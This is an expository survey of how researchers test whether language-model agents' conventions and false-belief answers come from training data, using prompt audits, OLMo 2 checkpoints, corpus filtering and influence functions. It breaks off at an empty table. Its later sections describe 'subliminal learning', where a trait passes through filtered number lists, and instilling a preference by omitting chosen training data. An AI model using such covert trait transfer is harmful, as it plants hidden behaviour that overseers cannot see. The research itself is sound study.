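Knowing the published result is different from knowing a strategy. An agent that knows only that groups end up agreeing can't use that knowledge to produce agreement, because it can't see the group and doesn't know which letter is ahead.

A strategy learned from reading could lead the group to agree, though not every sensible strategy does. In their second encounter, Llama 3.1 agents nearly always kept their letter after a match and took their partner's letter after a mismatch. If they always did this, a mismatched pair would swap letters, the number of agents holding each letter would never change, and a divided group would stay divided. Agreement must therefore come from departures from this rule, including the use of longer memories.

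One strategy that uses longer memories, fictitious play, has been in economics textbooks for decades. An agent works out how often its recent partners chose each name and picks the name with the highest expected score. If a share *b* of the remembered partners chose a name, its expected score in this game is 100*b* − 50(1 − *b*), so a name that three of the last five partners used has an expected score of 40 points. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) found that this rule described the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents better than a rule based on which names had scored well for the agent itself. Each agent could meet only three fixed neighbours, and in clustered networks the groups often stayed split between several names.

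A model that had read about fictitious play could therefore produce much of what Ashery and colleagues saw. Groups of such agents would often converge and would also give way to a large enough committed minority, because each agent bases its choices on those it has recently encountered. The successful takeovers rule out a fixed script, as argued in the reply, but the models could still have been using a textbook strategy. The sizes of the minorities are stronger evidence against recall. Published theory puts the tipping point between 10% and 40%, and an experiment with people found 25%. Models repeating this literature would be unlikely to produce tipping points of 2% in one case and 67% in another.

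The literature also gives no reason to prefer M to Q. Flint and colleagues repeated the game with pairs of words. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". These preferences presumably come from training in some way, but no published account of the naming game contains them.

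*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against recitation. Flint and colleagues had already measured GPT-4o's response probabilities for every possible memory, and Passaro and colleagues gave every agent these probabilities. Groups of 100,000 agents always chose "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other, but always chose "he" when each agent could meet only four fixed neighbours. The agents were identical in both cases, so the training data cannot explain the difference. Such reversals occurred in only two of 42 combinations of model and word pair, but one is enough to show that who meets whom can decide the outcome.

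Barrie and Törnberg are therefore right that the individual agents' strategy may well come from training text about games, but they are wrong about the group as a whole, because its choice of name and its tipping point depend on interactions that no agent could have recalled from its training data.

### What the prompt supplied

The prompt also called the game a partnership, stated the payoffs, told each player to maximise its points, and said that examining the history was important. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that results of this kind largely follow from the payoffs. In their view, the experiment shows that models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but does not show which norms they would form without one.

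The prompt in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's study told agents to use their history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed, which is close to a description of fictitious play. The finding that agents play this way therefore partly shows that they follow instructions.

Other studies of groups have put even more into the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) audited 576 simulations with groups of language models. In one, on the spread of fake news, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. Six models checked all the prompts and flagged about half as steering the agents too much, though their ratings agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

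### Predicting a group from its members

If a single agent's responses are enough to predict a group's behaviour, the group can produce that behaviour without knowing the published result. Flint and colleagues showed this for the naming game. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in 1,365 states. They recorded a model's choice probabilities in each state and had simulated agents choose words with those probabilities. The simulations closely matched groups of real models. Flint and colleagues also showed that as a group grows, one word becomes increasingly certain to win. The group size at which the outcome is fixed ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

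Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried the same approach on the spread of political posts. Each of 1,000 copies of the model Mistral 7B learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post, and decided whether to share it too. Baumann and Starnini first measured *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that a single agent shares when *m* of its *k* contacts have done so. An agent decides again each time another contact shares, so the probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have is

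*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

For example, if the probabilities at the first three decisions are 10%, 20% and 50%, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 64%. Predictions based on these measurements came close to the results of the full simulations, including the number of initial sharers a post needed to spread widely.

The measurements had to match each agent's situation, including its number of contacts. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared with a probability between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were often badly wrong. Similarly, in the naming game, testing agents with empty memories misses the bias that decides the outcome.

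These predictions make it easier to study where the single agent's responses came from, though they aren't enough to determine this. An investigator can look for leakage by varying one agent's prompt thousands of times, without rerunning a whole group.

### Remedies and their limits

Searching the training text is the most direct check, but it requires a public corpus. OLMo 2 has one, while none of the models in the naming-game study do. A search also works best for exact matches. Finding every description of coordination games, in any wording, would be much harder, and removing them would mean training a new model.

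Disguising the test takes less work. Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random strings and rewrote the prompt as a list and as a narrative, and the groups still reached a biased agreement. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that such changes hide much, since the structure of the game stays the same. De Nobili and colleagues disguise the test better, with no mention of a game, partner or points. The model only has to decide whether to add a word to a list. But the code then does most of what the players would otherwise have to work out.

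*The PIMMUR Principles* reports how disguise changed the results of a study of social balance, the theory that friendships and enmities settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". The share of groups of three that ended up balanced fell from 61% when the prompt labelled friends and enemies to 34% when agents had to infer these relationships from conversation. Hiding the labels also made the task harder, so lost recognition may not explain the whole drop. But the agents often remarked on an imbalance and chose to keep both friends anyway, which suggests that they had understood the situation. In a simulation of how social networks grow, by contrast, a few agents still collected far more friends than the rest after the researchers hid everyone's popularity.

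Changing the payoffs is a stronger test because the familiar answer can become wrong. If a similar prompt rewarded partners for choosing different letters, a model that kept matching would probably be recalling its training data. If it adapted, it would be responding to the payoffs, though it might still be using a strategy from a textbook. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing an entirely new game. The model would then have no published result to recall, but there would also be none of the human data that make the comparison interesting.

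Testers can also ask the model whether it recognises the experiment. In the PIMMUR audit, six recent models correctly named the purpose of a simulation in 65% of cases. In an earlier pilot with fewer papers and older models, the figure was 51%, so the problem is probably getting worse. But asking about social science theories can lead the model to think of one, and a model that recognises an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge while playing.

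The reasoning agents write during the experiment is better evidence. In the social balance study, some agents cited the theory by name when deciding whom to befriend. The naming-game transcripts can't be checked this way, because the prompt asked for the choice before the reason and the output stopped after six tokens.

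## Following the ability through the stages of training

Even if a model has never seen the answers to a test, post-training may have taught it the ability through rewards or chosen examples. The simplest check is to test the base model, because post-training cannot be the source of an ability the model had beforehand.

A base model's failure is weaker evidence that the ability comes from a later stage, because the model may fail for reasons that have little to do with the missing training. Ruis and colleagues (2023) reported that base models were not far above guessing at implicature, which is what a speaker implies without saying it. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-3 had scored 57.7% on the yes-or-no questions, but the base versions of OLMo 2 scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, so post-training had looked necessary partly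 because the older base models were weak.

Checkpoints allow a finer version of this check and also show the order in which abilities appear. If a model can report the book's location long before it can predict where John will look for the book, the first ability may be part of the second.

### The training record of OLMo 2

Few developers publish what this check requires, but the Allen Institute for AI did for OLMo 2, a family of models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. It released the training text, pretraining checkpoints and a copy of each model after every post-training step. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the 192 passages about moved objects to 17 open models from six families, and then to 50 evenly spaced pretraining checkpoints of each OLMo 2 model.

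They also looked for the passages in the training data. They excluded unlikely sources from OLMo 2's post-training data, which left 437,000 samples, few enough to search for the exact wording, and found no match. For pretraining, they ruled out code, mathematics, Wikipedia and academic papers as unlikely sources, then looked up the test's known web addresses in the index of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. The index had seven entries, but none of the saved pages contained the stories because the crawler had not loaded the parts that need JavaScript. OLMo 2 was therefore probably not trained on the passages, but the web search would have missed a copy at another address.

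### Grammar long before beliefs

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared progress on the belief stories with progress on BLiMP, a benchmark that covers 67 grammatical phenomena. They report that OLMo 2 passed 80% on grammar after 0.05% of its training tokens and rose above chance on the belief stories after 12.5%. They describe this as about 25 times longer, but 12.5 is 250 times 0.05. Their appendix, which plots the 7-billion-parameter model, gives different figures: under 25 billion tokens for grammar, and at least 300 billion for belief answers that stay above chance.

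A misplaced zero would explain most of this. According to Rivière and colleagues' study, the 7B model was trained on 3.9 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining, and 0.5% of that is about 20 billion. If the model learned grammar at 0.5%, both the appendix and the factor of 25 make sense. Whichever figures are right, it learned grammar much earlier.

This order is weak evidence that belief-tracking depends on grammar, because a model that masters grammar in the first 1% of its training will learn nearly everything else afterwards, whether or not those other abilities depend on grammar.

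"Above chance" also means less than it seems to. The table gives the percentage of stories each model got right at the end of the main stage of pretraining.

| What the character saw | Last sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move | "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Missed the move | "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Watched the move | "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
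| Watched the move | "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

The 7B model averages 57%, which is above chance. But without the word "thinks", it names the object's real location almost every time, regardless of what the character saw. The date this model rose above chance is therefore a poor guide to when it began to follow beliefs, if it ever did so generally.

A more informative measure is how much the character's knowledge changes the answer. A model might be right in a share *F* of the stories where the character missed the move and a share *T* of those where the character watched it. It then names the original location in *F* of the first group and 1 − *T* of the second, a difference of *F* + *T* − 1. The difference is zero if the model's answers don't depend on what the character saw, whichever location it names more often.

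| Last sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goes to get" | 2 points | 4 points | 44 points | 58 points |
| "thinks" | 4 points | 25 points | 13 points | 33 points |

By this measure, the two larger base models clearly respond to what the character knows, especially when "thinks" is absent. That verb pushes their answers so strongly towards the original location that it hides much of the effect.

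These scores also predate mid-training, a short stage on selected data that followed the main stage. OLMo 2's mid-training data included FLAN, a collection of tasks with example answers. Since the larger models already responded to what the character knew, neither FLAN nor post-training can have been the original source of this ability.

### The effect of "thinks"

Across the 17 models, the word "thinks" again improved answers about false beliefs and worsened answers about true ones. Larger models did better when the character had missed the move and worse when the character had watched it.

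Kouwenhoven and colleagues also attribute the effect to how people use "thinks", which hints at doubt because someone sure of a fact would normally say "knows". In OLMo 2, the effect developed during pretraining, so post-training did not create it.

They then tested whether they could produce the effect directly with steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's internal activity and seeing how its answers change. They used the post-trained 7B model because "thinks" made a large difference to its answers. For pairs of stories that differed only in the last sentence, they recorded the activity at the final token, subtracted the "goes to get" version from the "thinks" version, and called the result a "think vector". While the model read a new story, they added this vector to its activity or subtracted it. They built each story's vector only from other scenarios, so it could not contain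 that story's answer.

Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding the vector to stories without "thinks" raised accuracy when the character had missed the move and lowered it when the character had watched. Subtracting it from stories with "thinks" did the opposite. The exception was that adding the vector to false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps because the extra steering disrupted the model.

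The experiment gives good evidence that this pattern of activity causes the shift in answers. It is less clear that the pattern represents only the verb, because the paired sentences also differ in other words ("thinks the keys are in the" and "goes to get the keys from the"). Steering a finished model also can't show when the pattern formed, so the evidence that the bias formed in pretraining comes from the checkpoints.

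### Plain facts before beliefs

Rivière and colleagues used the same 192 passages to compare OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of open models. All the Pythia models they tested, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, stayed at chance throughout training, as did the 1B version of OLMo 2. The 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 improved, but only towards the end of the main stage.

Pythia was trained on 299 billion tokens, while the OLMo 2 models were trained on between 3.9 and 5 trillion. Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both enough parameters and enough text. The token counts fit this well, since 299 billion is about where Kouwenhoven and colleagues put the 7B model's earliest stable success. Pythia's training may have ended too soon. But the two families were also trained on different text, so quantity may not be the whole explanation.

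Rivière and colleagues then examined what the 13B model could do before its belief answers improved. They paired each passage with four new unfinished sentences, making 768 prompts. To complete them, the model had to say where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who had first put it in its place, and who had moved it. The model learned to answer the questions about the two locations and the mover earlier than those about beliefs, and answered them more accurately. One would expect this order if its belief answers draw on a record of what happened in the story.

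That record had a gap. Throughout pretraining, when the model was asked who had first put the object in its place, it tended to name the person who moved it later. Rewording both questions to use "put" did not help. This is strange because in John's story, John is the one who put the book in the box, and the model predicts his belief best.

The mover always knows where the object is, but the model's answers about the mover's beliefs depended on the word "thinks" and on what the other character had seen. The verb changed the odds between the two locations by a factor of about nine, and the other character's knowledge changed them by a factor of about two and a half. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities instead of one unified ability. Their timeline supports the claim that tracking facts helps with tracking beliefs, but these errors make it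 hard to believe that the model works out each character's view from a complete account of events.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how far an argument from order can be trusted. They built harder tasks out of simpler ones, so they knew each harder task's components. One task was to turn "run" into "running" and then write it in capitals. They followed 91 such tasks through the training of models from four families. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 between models.

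In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its components. In the other 22, more than a quarter, it appeared before at least one of them, presumably in part because a test of a component can be hard for reasons specific to that test. The similarity between models also fell sharply when Liu and colleagues dated each ability by the point at which a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. The order in which abilities appear is a useful clue about what an ability is built from, but researchers still have to confirm it by interfering with the supposed component.

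### Two readings of the 13B model

The results of the two OLMo 2 studies seem to conflict on the most informative items, the false-belief stories that don't use the word "thinks". Rivière and colleagues describe the 13B model as systematically below chance on them, at 29.5% accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report 54%.

The two figures differ mostly because of when in training the models were tested. The lower figure is an average over all the pretraining checkpoints that Rivière and colleagues tested, many of which fell early in training because the spacing was logarithmic. In a note to their results, they report that the final checkpoint did slightly better than chance on these items, which agrees with the 54%. The studies also calculated word probabilities in slightly different ways, but that isn't needed to explain the difference.

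Around the time the 13B model improved on these stories, it suddenly got worse at stories in which the character had watched the move and the sentence contained "thinks". In both cases it named the original location more often, so part of the late improvement may be a growing preference for that location. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because the finished model still named the new location in 90% of the stories where the character had watched the move and the sentence didn't contain "thinks".

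The agreement between the studies is also less reassuring than it looks, because they tested the same training runs with the same passages. In another run, the ability might have appeared at a different point. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten Pythia runs with different random starting points at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models succeeded early, some late and some never. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten succeeded, but at different times.

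Baherwani and colleagues also found that success came abruptly, when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Inserting those attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint therefore already had much of what the task required, and the date of success marked when the model learned the last part. Nobody appears to have repeated this with belief stories in models as large as OLMo 2 13B, so it is unclear how much their dates would vary. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the order in which abilities appear varies less than the dates.

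### What post-training changed

In post-training, OLMo 2 first learned to imitate chosen replies (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of replies, one better than the other (direct preference optimisation). The last stage was reinforcement learning on answers that a computer could check.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues expected these stages to help with belief stories, since they reward a model for coordinating with its user. The results were mixed:

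- The smaller models improved somewhat on false beliefs, mainly after supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.
- The 32B model gained least on false beliefs and became markedly worse when the character had watched the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised the general plot of the test.
- The 1B model also became worse at stories in which the character had watched, when "thinks" was absent.
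- Otherwise, post-training made little difference to true beliefs.

For the 13B model, Rivière and colleagues found that accuracy improved most clearly on the false-belief stories without "thinks", where the model can't use the verb as a cue. Accuracy on the stories with "thinks" barely changed at any stage. So post-training strengthened an ability the base model already partly had, but did not change its main bias.

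Other comparisons also suggest that instruction tuning modestly improves accuracy on belief stories. Across the 17 models, it raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.4, enough to take a model from 60% to 68%. It also weakened the effect of "thinks", but further training for reasoning strengthened that effect again. When Trott and colleagues accounted for the number of parameters and training tokens in their larger sample of 41 models, instruction tuning did not reliably predict accuracy.

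The change is bigger for a skill closer to what chatbots do every day, explaining what a speaker means by a reply. Yu and colleagues took scenarios and opening lines from existing tests, had GPT-4o write two possible replies to each, and kept the examples that passed their own checks. In one example, a colleague answers "Are you going to the gym?" either by admitting to having been lazy lately or by asking, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Each tested model had to explain what the speaker meant and why someone might choose that reply, and GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of ten. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got about 6, while models trained with preference optimisation generally got 8 or more. In direct comparisons for OLMo 2 7B, GPT-4.1 preferred the later version to the base model 89% of the time.

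The base models' scores are again good evidence that part of the ability came from pretraining. It is harder to judge how much post-training added, because post-training also teaches models to write clear explanations. GPT-4o, itself a post-trained model, also wrote the reference explanations, although people had checked them. Human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4.1's scores, but they too may have rewarded good writing. OLMo 2 32B did not improve steadily through post-training. GPT-4.1 preferred the base model to the fine-tuned one in 57% of comparisons, and the large gain came only with preference optimisation.

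Post-training can also appear to damage a social ability. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) compared five base models from the Llama and Mistral families with their post-trained versions, measuring the probability each model gave to the correct one of two options. After post-training, all five scored 0.05 to 0.29 higher on questions about plain facts, but 0.05 to 0.16 lower when they had to predict what the victim of a deception would do.

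Aoshima and Akiyama conclude that better reading comprehension does not guarantee better theory of mind. That may be right, but their example suggests another explanation for the decline. Lisa buys a herbal tea that she doesn't know is toxic, because the company left this off the label. The right answer is that she will drink it regularly, and the wrong one is that she will return it immediately and report the company to the authorities. Developers use post-training to steer models towards responsible answers, so a model might choose the second option without having lost track of what Lisa knows. These were also small models from 2023 and 2024, and most of the base versions scored below chance on the deception questions.

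### What a date leaves open

The checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B and 32B show that sensitivity to a character's knowledge arose in the main stage of pretraining. Outsiders can't run this check on most commercial models because the developers publish neither the base model nor its checkpoints. The check therefore can't settle whether OpenAI trained GPT-4 on false-belief tasks, as Pang and colleagues suspected.

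An ability that appears early in training did not necessarily emerge. Developers choose the pretraining data, and if they deliberately added thousands of false-belief stories, the base model would have the ability, but it would have been trained in. The search of OLMo 2's data does not address this possibility, because it looked for 192 particular passages, not for similar stories.

Knowing when an ability appeared in training also does not show what the model computes. Sahin and colleagues traced part of one model's false-belief answers to components that also respond to copied variables in computer code, a connection that a series of test scores would not have revealed.

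The largest gap in the evidence is which pretraining text produced the ability. It could have been stories, textbooks or the many ordinary sentences in which "thinks" introduces a mistaken belief. Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so a model trains on roughly the same mixture before and after an ability appears. Knowing exactly when the ability appeared would therefore not identify the documents that mattered.

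## Removing the suspected source from the training text

The most direct way to find out which documents mattered is to train the model again without them. An investigator trains two models that differ only in whether their training text includes the suspected source, such as stories about mistaken beliefs, and gives both the same test. If only the model trained on the stories passes, the stories were necessary, but if both pass, the rest of the text was enough. Linguists have run this kind of experiment on grammar for several years, and their results are the best guide to how experiments on mistaken beliefs might turn out.

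### Grammar without examples

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days". In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed this rare pattern from a corpus of 100 million words, roughly as much language as a child experiences. The 2,448 examples they found made up about 0.02% of the utterances, and they repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same. They then tested whether models preferred each of 2,027 correct phrases to all four faulty versions of it, such as "a five beautiful days". Random guessing would succeed 1 time in 16, or 6.25%. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without the pattern scored 47%.

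Misra and Mahowald also removed related patterns to find out where the 47% came from. When they trained models without phrases that treat a plural quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", the models assigned the unseen pattern a 36.5% lower probability on average. Removing a much larger random portion of the corpus did little extra harm. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days", which look most similar to the unseen pattern, made almost no difference, so a researcher's guess about the source can easily be wrong.

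Patil and colleagues (2024) applied the same method, which they call filtered corpus training, to 15 grammatical phenomena. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which presents this work, reports that accuracy generally fell only a little, even in small models. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found no consistent effect of removing direct examples. Removal even seemed to help with one phenomenon, question formation, perhaps because the removed sentences were complex and the remaining text was easier to learn from.

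These results make it plausible that a model could learn to track a character's beliefs without reading any standard false-belief story. But grammar is probably easier to learn this way, because most of these patterns fit inside one sentence, while John's belief depends on events several sentences apart.

### Designing the experiment for beliefs

"False-belief stories" could mean several things, and each choice of what to remove tests a different explanation.

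| Text to remove | What it would mean if the ability disappeared |
|---|---|
| Descriptions and retellings of the false-belief task | The model had learned the published test |
| All stories in which someone is mistaken about a fact | It needed examples of mistaken belief, in whatever form |
| Sentences with "thinks", "believes" and similar verbs | It learned about beliefs from the words people use for them |
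| Dialogue | It learned from exchanges between people who know different things |

Removing verbs such as "thinks" would leave the model little text from which to learn what they mean, so the test would have to use sentences without them, such as "John looks for the book in the". Even all four removals together might miss a source. The components that Sahin and colleagues traced also respond to computer code, so a model may learn part of the skill from text with no people in it.

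Stories about mistaken beliefs are harder to find than a grammatical construction. Misra and Mahowald could search for an article, an adjective, a number and a plural noun in a row. In a check by hand, their search found 17 of 18 examples. To see whether missed examples could explain their results, they replaced 300 of the phrases with scrambled versions, and the models' scores hardly changed. No such pattern identifies a plot, so another language model would have to label the documents, and even rare mistakes could leave many stories in the corpus. If a corpus contained a million stories about mistaken beliefs and the filter caught 99% of them, 10,000 would remain, four times the number of phrases that Misra and Mahowald removed.

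The replacement text also matters. If the investigator swapped the stories for encyclopedia articles, the second model would have read less fiction, and that alone might explain a lower score. Better replacements would be stories of similar length in which people move things around and nobody is mistaken. A third model, trained with an equally large random selection of stories removed instead, would show how much losing text in general lowers the score.

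Each condition needs several training runs, because models trained on the same text can differ by chance. Misra and Mahowald averaged three runs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of grammar, used five, and paired each retrained model with a model trained on the full text from the same random initial weights and in the same text order. If the removal had no effect, either model in a pair would be equally likely to score higher, and the full-text model would score higher in all five pairs with a probability of 1/2⁵, or about 3%. With three pairs the probability is 1/8, too high to rule out luck. At five runs per condition, a belief experiment with the full text, the removal and the random control would need about 15 models.

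The investigator should also decide in advance which abilities the model should keep. A model that has lost only its grasp of beliefs should still handle grammar normally and report where the book is and who moved it. If scores on these tasks fall too, the removal has damaged reading comprehension generally. For the belief stories, the best measure is again how much the model's answers change depending on what the character saw.

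The biggest practical obstacle is how large the models and training text must be. The Pythia models that Rivière and colleagues tested stayed at chance, and the models in a small experiment would probably do the same with or without the stories. That result could be mistaken for proof that the stories don't matter. The OLMo 2 results suggest that a useful comparison needs at least 7 billion parameters, preferably 13 billion, and hundreds of billions of tokens, thousands of times as much text as Misra and Mahowald's corpus.

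### What researchers have tried so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment for false beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues wrote that settling whether OLMo 2 had learned stereotyped responses to words such as "thinks" would require pretraining on curated text without the standard false-belief formats. The claim that language models acquire theory of mind from general text, without needing the published tests, has therefore apparently not been checked in the most direct way.

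The closest work, *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), changed the fine-tuning data rather than the pretraining data. It trained five copies of a model on sets of stories in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the stories had at least one question that required theory of mind. The model needed a high share of such stories to score well on a separate benchmark. But every copy started from a pretrained model, so even the 0% copy had probably already been trained on many stories about mistaken beliefs.

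Researchers can also remove text by date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. They also trained pairs of models with the same architecture, one on the old text and one on the modern web, and compared how well the models wrote computer programs. The same comparison would work for reasoning about beliefs. The false-belief task dates from 1983, so if the documents are dated correctly, the old text cannot contain it and researchers do not have to search for retellings of the task.

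If such a model passed, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't recalling the test. It would not show that the model had worked out for itself that people can hold mistaken beliefs, because old literature is full of examples, such as Romeo killing himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the two kinds of text differ in far more than their coverage of psychology.

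### Tracing answers back to documents

Training 15 large models is expensive, so researchers often estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining. An influence function does this for each piece of training text. It starts from the gradient, which is the list of small changes to the weights that would alter the loss fastest. If *g* is the gradient for one training sentence, *q* is the gradient for the test and *N* is the number of training sentences, then removing the sentence changes the test loss by roughly

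*q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g* / *N*.

*H* describes how the training loss curves around the finished weights. It is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it. A large positive result means that learning the sentence and doing well on the test require similar changes to the weights, so the model would probably do worse on the test without that sentence.

Dai and colleagues used this method to look for indirect evidence, meaning sentences that help a model learn a construction without containing it. They trained models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored every sentence for its influence on each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena. One item tests whether a model matches "patients" with "themselves" rather than "itself", even with other words in between. One of the helpful sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray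 themselves", which has the same agreement in a simpler form.

Dai and colleagues then checked the scores by retraining. For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 most influential indirect sentences, about 2.5% of the text. In all 15 phenomena and from all five starting points, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. For the five phenomena with at least 60,000 direct examples, removing 60,000 of those lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect sentences did, though other direct examples remained in the text.

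If beliefs work like grammar, the training text that most affects a model's answer to John's story may not be similar stories. An investigator could use influence scores to find sources that nobody had thought to remove. For the belief stories, the test quantity could be the log odds of one location versus the other.

The method has several weaknesses:

- It can miss redundant evidence. If a million stories teach the same lesson, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and each gets a low score even though the model needs the group. This is a serious problem for something as common as mistaken belief.
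- The scores describe how the finished model would respond to a small change in a sentence's weight. They do not reliably predict the size of the effect when someone actually removes the text and trains again.
- An influential sentence may affect the test score without teaching the ability. Dai and colleagues found the largest losses mostly in phenomena their models had barely learned, where the removal may only have shifted a preference for certain wordings.
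- It requires the model's weights and its training text, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

Scoring takes little computing compared with retraining, but checking the scores takes a lot. To check scores, Dai and colleagues trained 270 small models, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

### Traits with no visible source

All these methods assume that the source of an ability is recognisable once someone has found it. Cloud and colleagues (2026) challenged this assumption in their work on "subliminal learning", which showed that a model can pick up another model's trait from text that does not mention the trait.

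Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the system prompt. The student becomes more likely to choose cats when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

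In their own experiments, Nief and colleagues used 10,000 lists per student. In the best case with Qwen's standard system prompt, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Without that prompt at test time, the share was only 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they conclude that it is a fragile product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. That conclusion now looks too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in a small Pythia model while training all its weights.

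Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by a shared starting point, and found no transfer between models with different initial weights. A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting weights by a small change *d*, and the matrix *J* describes how the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*, and the overlap of this direction with *d* is

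*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the love of cats can come along with the numbers. With different starting weights, the same change *d* might have nothing to do with cats.

Tang and colleagues found that transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same model, but that it can also occur when they don't. They counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal became stronger than any control student's. When the teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students met this threshold, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and had been trained on their text in a different order, 19% met it, with a median increase of 0.8 points,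 though the largest was 61. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its number lists, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

Modern training text contains a lot of writing by other models, which complicates removal experiments. An investigator could remove every story about beliefs and still leave in text written by a model that is good at tracking beliefs. If the new model passed the test, its ability might have come partly from that other model. The risk is greatest in post-training, where a developer may train a model on replies from another version of the same model.

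The number-list experiments are limited evidence of a risk for theory of mind. They mostly involve simple preferences for animals, trees or colours, while following a character's beliefs requires the model to combine facts from across a story. A general tendency such as warmth seems likelier to transfer. A suitable control is to train another student on text the same teacher produced before it acquired the trait, as Tang and colleagues did.

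Removing data can also create a trait. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on random numbers without a teacher model. They used influence scores to find the numbers that pushed a model away from naming elephants as its favourite animal, and left those numbers out of the loss. The model became more likely to choose elephants. An investigator who removes the text with the most influence on a false-belief test could change the score in the same way, without removing anything that taught the model about beliefs. It is therefore safer to choose the text by its content and to test the models on new stories that played no part in the choice.

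## Training agents that have read nothing

Agents trained from scratch in simulated worlds start with random weights and never see human writing. If they learn to follow, help or outwit one another, the ability must come from the reward, the environment or the learning method. Removing one kind of text from a language model's training data is less conclusive, because the remaining text may teach the same thing. Experiments with these agents can show that a social ability doesn't require human text, but not that a language model acquired its own version without it. The abilities studied this way are also much simpler than tracking what another person believes.

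### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. At each step after that, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite score. The agents earned no points for touching a box or a ramp, but both teams learned to use them.

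| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
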